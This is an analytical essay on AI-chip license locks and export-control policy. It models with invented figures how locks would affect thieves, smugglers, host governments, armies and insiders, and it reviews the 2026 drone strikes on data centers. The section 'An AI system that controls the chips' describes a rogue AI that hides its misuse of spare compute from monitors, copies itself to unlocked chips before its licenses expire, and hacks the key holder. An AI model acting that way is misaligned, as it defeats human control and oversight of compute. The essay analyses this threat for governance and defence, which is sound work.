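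The chip industry opposes even this version of tracking. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) calls the proposed mechanisms untested and potentially infeasible, and warns that rushing them could damage trust in American chips. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said in technical discussions that they could of course do it, although they never put this in writing, according to Newsroom America. The CAIS Action Fund argues that tracking would help exports, because the United States could safely sell to countries it now restricts. In line with this argument, the June text requires Commerce's report to include any recommendations for loosening export controls on chips that have the mechanisms.

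The Act's best chance of becoming law is as part of the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. By July, the Act was one of three chip bills in a package of changes to the Senate's version, according to *Tech* (2026), a news item posted by the Office of Senator Jim Banks. The others were the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of the most advanced AI chips to China for 18 months, and the MATCH Act, which would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed, and he gave it on December 3, as Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Congressional leaders expected to release the final text within days, but the wording could still change before Congress votes.

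If Congress passes the Act in its June form, it will not directly stop whoever seizes chips from using them, and chips in a smuggler's hidden data center or at an expropriated site will keep running. Moolenaar's claim about denying adversaries computing power holds only if somebody acts on what the checks reveal, by arresting a smuggler or refusing to sell to the same customer again.

People who want full off-switches, including Petrie and the drafters of several proposed AI treaties, would close that gap by requiring permission for computation itself. They would also have to persuade buyers to accept the authorizer's power over them. An owner that wants a lock for its own protection doesn't need such a law, and the Act wouldn't prevent this. The owner would still need the chipmaker's help, though, and Nvidia has promised never to build a kill switch.

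## Whether locked chips shift the offense-defense balance over compute

Even if a chipmaker built a tamper-resistant lock and the people with the keys refused to unlock the chips for an attacker, the lock would matter only to attackers who wanted to run the chips, which the first premise assumes they do. An attacker who only wants to deprive the owner of the chips doesn't need a license to run them.

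### Taking, using and destroying

Political scientists have long argued about whether wars become more likely when attacking is easy. Their central concept is the offense-defense balance, which favors offense when it is easier to destroy an opponent's army and take its land than to protect one's own, and favors defense when the reverse is true. *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (Glaser and Kaufmann, 1998) defines the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed, so a higher ratio favors the defender.

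An attacker may want to use AI chips where they are, carry them off or destroy them, and the ratio of the attacker's cost to the defender's is different for each aim. Suppose, with invented figures, that an owner and its government spend $100 million defending a site with 100,000 chips. If capturing the site in working order would cost an attacker $2 billion and wrecking it with drones would cost $200 million, the ratio is 20 for capture and 2 for destruction.

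If the owner adds a $10 million lock that would cost a captor $1.5 billion to remove, as in the earlier tampering example, using the chips costs the attacker $3.5 billion in all. The ratio for that aim rises to about 32. The ratio for destruction falls slightly, to 1.8, because the lock adds to the owner's spending but doesn't stop drones.

Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, argues that war is far more likely when conquest is easy. This gives little support to chip locks, because locks leave conquest as easy as before and only make it less rewarding. A data center is also a small prize by the standards of war. Even at a generous $40,000 per H100-equivalent, the chips in the world's largest site in May 2026 were worth about $30 billion. A lock is more likely to affect what an invading army does with a data center than whether it invades.

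### What an attacker stands to gain

The first section's payoff formula left out attackers who gain from the owner's loss. A fuller version puts the expected gain at

p(uV + S + D) − C

- p is the chance that the attack succeeds.
- V is the value of full use of the chips. (In the first section, V covered the whole haul.)
- u is the share of that value the attacker actually gets, after the cost and delay of unlocking.
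- S is the residual value of everything else the attacker captures.
- D is what the attacker gains because the owner no longer has the site.
- C is the cost of the attack, which the attacker pays even if it fails.

A lock lowers only u. If u would otherwise be 1, the expected gain falls by p(1 − u)V.

The table applies this to two attackers, again with invented figures. One is short of chips and wants to use the ones at the site. The other is at war with the owner's country and mainly wants to deprive it of the site. Each can spend $2 billion for a 60% chance of capturing the site, or $200 million for an 80% chance of wrecking it with drones. An attacker who captures locked chips gets 10% of their value.

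| | Wants to use the chips | Wants to deprive the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Value of full use (V) | $4 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Residual value (S) | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Gain from the owner's loss (D) | $0.5 billion | $5 billion |
| **Expected gain from capture, no lock** | +$1.3 billion | +$1.9 billion |
| **Expected gain from capture, with a lock** | −$0.86 billion | +$1.63 billion |
| **Expected gain from a drone strike** | +$0.2 billion | +$3.8 billion |

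Locking the chips makes capturing them not worthwhile for an attacker who wants to use them, but it hardly affects one who wants to deprive the owner of them, because that attacker would have used drones to destroy them anyway.

But the attacker who wanted the chips may still attack. Its best remaining option is the drone strike, which still brings a small gain, so the lock leads it to destroy the chips instead of capturing them. If the fear of retaliation added more than $200 million to the cost of a strike, this attacker would not attack at all. Whether a lock prevents an attack or only changes its form can therefore depend on how firmly the owner's side would punish destruction.

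An asset's value to an attacker also gives it some protection. Japanese troops had orders to take the oil centers of the Dutch East Indies undamaged because Japan needed the oil. An army that can't run a captured data center because its chips are locked has less reason to spare it or the people inside. The owner could give the army some reason to do so by offering to trade licenses for the return of an intact site, but the offer would also create a stronger incentive to capture the site.

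A lock may even help an attacker who wants to deprive the owner of compute, since cutting the cables or disabling the authorizer could stop the chips without an attack on the site. The formula describes a single attack on a single site, so it doesn't include this new method, which may take fewer resources.

### The attacks of 2026

The military attacks on data centers reported in 2026 aimed to damage them, not capture them. *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets* (Hall, 2026) describes strikes in the Gulf, Russia and Ukraine as a new front in war.

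Chan (2026) notes in *Iran's revenge* that the Amazon sites that Iranian drones damaged in March have guards, fences, cameras and alarms to keep out intruders, but these can't stop missiles. The owner has thus already paid for some protection against people who want to take the equipment, but for very little against attacks meant to destroy it.

Amazon warned at the time that recovery would be "prolonged" (Bloomberg, *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain*, 2026). By September, some customers' data was permanently lost (Tangermann, *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data*, 2026).

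In October Ukrainian drones took out three data centers belonging to Yandex, a company often compared to Google, in retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukraine's own data centers, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. Several parts of one target, a 63-megawatt campus in Kaluga, went offline, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia*. DCD's *Third strike on Yandex data center in Russia* places the third strike in Vladimir. In mid-October, CNA's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data centre in attack on AI ambitions* (2026) presented a further strike as aimed partly at Russian AI.

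Koopmanschap and Barten treat 10 megawatts as enough to power roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. By that measure, the Kaluga campus could have powered about 63,000 of them if it had held nothing else. Yandex provides cloud services to much of Russia, so the actual number was probably far lower.

License locks would not have protected any of these sites, because almost all the attacker's gain came from the owner's loss. The strikes are a reason not to assume that a wartime attacker wants the chips, though they don't prove that no army would try to capture a data center, since neither Iran nor Ukraine had troops near the ones it hit. Smuggling is the strongest evidence for the first premise, because people who pay full price for chips and hide them in a data center clearly intend to use them.

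### Sabotage as a strategy

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect governments to attack each other's AI projects and think the threat could keep the peace. They argue that if one state alone were about to build superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks), it would endanger its rivals whether it kept control of the AI or lost it. They predict that the rivals would disable the project first, and that states would hold back because they knew this. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction.

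Their example of an escalation ladder has five steps:

1. spying on the developer's staff and communications
2. covert sabotage, such as quietly degrading a training run
3. open cyberattacks on data centers or their power plants
4. physical attacks on the same targets, which they think are probably unnecessary
5. wider hostilities, including threats to things unrelated to AI

Defending against all this would be very hard. Hendrycks and colleagues say nothing can currently protect an above-ground data center from hypersonic missiles. Burying one would make construction take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and spies and hackers could still get in.

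A state that sabotages a rival for these reasons gains only D, so a lock on the rival's chips wouldn't dissuade it. Hendrycks and colleagues do want chips that need regular authorization and shut down if they are taken into a prohibited country, but mainly to reduce the number of working chips that reach terrorists and small hostile states. They worry that the threat of sabotage might not restrain these groups. They don't expect the locks to be perfect.

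Hendrycks and colleagues also want data centers to stay vulnerable. They propose an understanding against fortifying AI sites, similar to the 1972 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defenses so that each could still retaliate. *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (2024), which presents a mathematical model of arming and war, also finds that a greater advantage for offense can sometimes lead to better outcomes. A lock, unlike a bunker, is compatible with Hendrycks and colleagues' plan because it makes chips less useful to a thief but leaves them just as exposed to sabotage.

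Locks could also replace some attacks. Hendrycks and colleagues mention "joint off-switches" as a way for several countries to disable a project together. If rivals each held one of the keys needed to run a large cluster, an alarmed government could refuse to use its key instead of launching missiles, and the chips could restart once the dispute was over. But the lock would have to withstand tampering by whoever held the chips, possibly a superpower with years to work on them, and a government that suspected its rival of secretly unlocking chips would keep its missiles ready.

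Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, questions whether leaders would be willing to commit to attacking another country's AI program. If they aren't, threatening an attack won't deter anyone. Barnett adds that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI developers would probably also be worried enough to follow through.

A threatened state could also scatter its chips across small sites. Koopmanschap and Barten note that satellites reliably find data centers above about 10 megawatts but may miss smaller ones. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* models training runs of up to two years across many sites, each with at most the computing power of 16 H100s, connected over ordinary internet. A run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations would need 34 sites and about $31 million of hardware. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> would need 4,706 sites and $3.8 billion of hardware, and would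 produce a model only as good as one trained with 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations at a single site. Scattering would therefore protect a modest project but be a wasteful way to build a leading model.

Many small sites are harder to guard against burglars than one large campus. If fear of drones leads owners to spread their chips across small sites, theft will get easier and locks will become more useful.

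### Other ways to get computing power

An attacker who wants to use AI and finds the chips locked is more likely to rent chips or steal a trained model than to bomb the data center, because bombing it doesn't give the attacker any computing power.

At the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, 100,000 chips rent for about $1.75 billion a year. Renting them for a year therefore costs less than the hypothetical $2 billion for capturing the site, and it carries no risk of war. A government that can rent openly would have little reason to seize chips. One under export controls might rent through a front company, but the provider could cut it off if it discovered who the customer was. Barnett recommends that governments steer small buyers toward renting because it keeps the chips in large sites that are easy to track.

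Stealing a model requires even fewer resources, because a finished model can run on only a few GPUs, as Barnett points out. Hendrycks and colleagues consider it implausible that AI companies could keep a superpower from stealing their models. Trying to prevent this might take years and would drive away many of the companies' foreign researchers, so Hendrycks and colleagues advise companies to concentrate on stopping terrorists and disloyal employees.

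Locks probably wouldn't lead to many more thefts of AI models by hacking. Hacking an AI company was already so much easier than capturing a data center that a government able to do it had no reason to wait until chips were locked. If locks did lead an attacker to hack instead of capturing a data center, the owner would usually be better off, because it would keep its chips, its staff and its own copy of the model.

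### Searching for flaws in the lock

The share of use a captor regains, u, can rise as people find flaws in the lock. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* examines simple models of invasions and of cyberattacks that exploit software flaws. In both, extra investment by both sides favors offense when investment is low and defense when it is high.

A crude example shows how this can happen with software. Suppose the lock's firmware has ten exploitable flaws, and the attacker and defender search for them independently and with equal effort. The defender fixes every flaw it finds. The attacker succeeds if it finds at least one that the defender missed.

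| Chance that each side finds any given flaw | Chance that the attacker succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 9% |

At first, more searching mostly helps the attacker, because the defender has not yet found most of the flaws. Later, the defender has fixed nearly all of them.

A seizure interrupts this process. Suppose it happens when each side has a 90% chance of finding any given flaw. If both could keep searching until they reached 99%, the attacker's chance of success would fall to 9%. But a captor refuses firmware updates, so only its own search still counts, and its chance of success rises to about 65%. The owner therefore needs to do most of its searching before it loses the chips. AI that makes searching easier for everyone would help an owner that used it early and thoroughly while it still had the chips, but after a seizure it would help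 only the captor.

### The advantage of holding the keys

A lock lowers u for everyone except the people who can sign licenses. If the authorizer's government seized a foreign site, it could order the licenses to continue and use the chips in full, while its enemies would get almost nothing from capturing the same site. The lock therefore shifts the balance toward whoever holds the signing keys, which may be the attacker.

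When a country arms itself to feel safer, its neighbors often feel less safe and arm themselves in response. Political scientists call this the security dilemma, and it is mildest when everyone can see that the new weapons are useful only for defense. A chip lock is purely defensive when the chips' owner holds the keys, because the owner can't threaten anyone else with it, but a foreign keyholder could also use the lock against a lawful buyer.

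Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 5% chance each year that a foreign authorizer will shut off its chips for the whole year. It expects to lose 5% of its computing, so it should be willing to pay about 5% more for equally good chips without a lock. A cautious government might pay far more, because the shutdown would probably come in a crisis, when it needed the chips most.

For now, few buyers have an equally good alternative. AI chips depend on TSMC, ASML and the only three companies that make high-bandwidth memory, as Koopmanschap and Barten note. This concentration gives an authorizer backed by the United States and its allies a strong position, but imposing locks would give other countries another reason to build their own factories. Barnett calls the present concentration an asset worth preserving because it makes new chips easy to monitor.

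Buyers could respond much sooner by stockpiling. Barnett warns that governments expecting a ban on advanced AI might hoard chips beforehand, and governments expecting compulsory locks would have the same incentive to hoard unlocked ones. Those stockpiles would be attractive targets for seizure.

### An AI system that controls the chips

An AI system that takes over a data center through software doesn't need to break the lock, because the site's own software keeps renewing the chips' licenses. License expiry stops the AI system only if it can't get the licenses renewed. Attestation helps only if it reveals the change of control, and it won't if the firmware is unaltered.

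The authorizer could ask for evidence that the AI system couldn't easily fake. For example, two employees might have to visit the site each week and confirm the renewal with physical keys that never connect to its network. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter arrangement, a treaty led by the United States and China. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility, and inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. An inspector can pull a plug without relying on software that the AI system controls. But people who rely on a screen to tell them what the machines are doing can still be wrong, and an AI system that did its assigned work well while using spare capacity for itself might not alarm them.

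Expiring licenses become more useful if the AI system has spread to many sites and some owners can't or won't switch it off. Barnett describes future systems that could acquire computing power, copy themselves to new servers and adapt to attempts to shut them down. A RAND report that Barnett cites considers extreme responses, including high-altitude electromagnetic pulses that would wreck electronics on the ground, and attempts to shut down the global internet. Barnett thinks even these might not be enough. If nearly all AI chips needed licenses, the authorizers could halt the chips within days by no longer signing new licenses, and the chips would still work afterwards.

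Pausing all of the world's roughly 20 million frontier AI chips would cost about $970 million a day at $2 per chip-hour, so authorizers would hesitate unless the danger was obvious. Meanwhile, the AI system could move to chips without locks. With seven-day licenses, it would have an average of three and a half days before they expired, and copying a one-terabyte model over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes only a little over two hours.

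Almost all AI chips would need locks. If 1% of the world's 20.2 million chips had none, about 200,000 chips would be unlocked, and a model that needed 16 chips could run 12,500 copies on them. Someone would have to find those chips and switch them off by hand. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner.

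The authorizer's keys would be another weak point, because an AI system that could take over data centers might also hack the authorizer. The authorizer would therefore need to keep offline both its keys and the means of changing the approved list.

### The five seizers compared

| Seizer | Main source of gain | Effect of a good lock on the decision to seize | Likely alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
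| Thief or smuggler | Using or selling the chips | Large | Unlocked chips, renting |
| Host government | Using the chips and the site | Large if the authorizer holds firm | Pressure on the authorizer |
| Invading army | The owner's loss, or territory | Small | Bombing |
| Insider | Unauthorized computing, or resale | None for computing, large for resale | Stealing the model |
| AI system | Computing | Small until nearly all chips have locks | Unlocked chips |

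Smugglers are the easiest to discourage, because they usually pay for the chips. Suppose a smuggler buys a chip for $40,000, has a 75% chance of delivering it, and can sell it in China for $60,000. The expected profit is $5,000. A lock that took away just over a tenth of the chip's value to the buyer would wipe that out. Thieves pay nothing, so a lock has to destroy much more of the value to deter them. Smugglers also can't get around the lock by scattering the chips, because every chip still needs its license. Scattering does hide the chips from inspectors, and *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* estimates that it only about triples the cost of a 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP training run.

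A host government can almost certainly take a site on its own territory, so its decision depends mainly on what the site is worth afterwards. In the earlier example, where expropriation cost $4 billion, the lock turns a $3 billion gain into a $1 billion loss if the government has replacement chips and a $3 billion loss if it doesn't. This is a strong deterrent unless the government expects to frighten the authorizer into signing.

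If an invading army captures a site with 100,000 locked chips, the locks keep the army from using them, at least for a while. The locks don't prevent the invasion, and they raise the risk that the army will destroy a site it can't use.

An insider who smuggles chips out of the building faces the same lock as any other thief, but the lock doesn't affect an insider who runs unauthorized programs on chips still in their racks, because those chips have valid licenses. Limiting who can start large jobs and requiring a second person to approve them would do more to prevent this misuse than any hardware lock.
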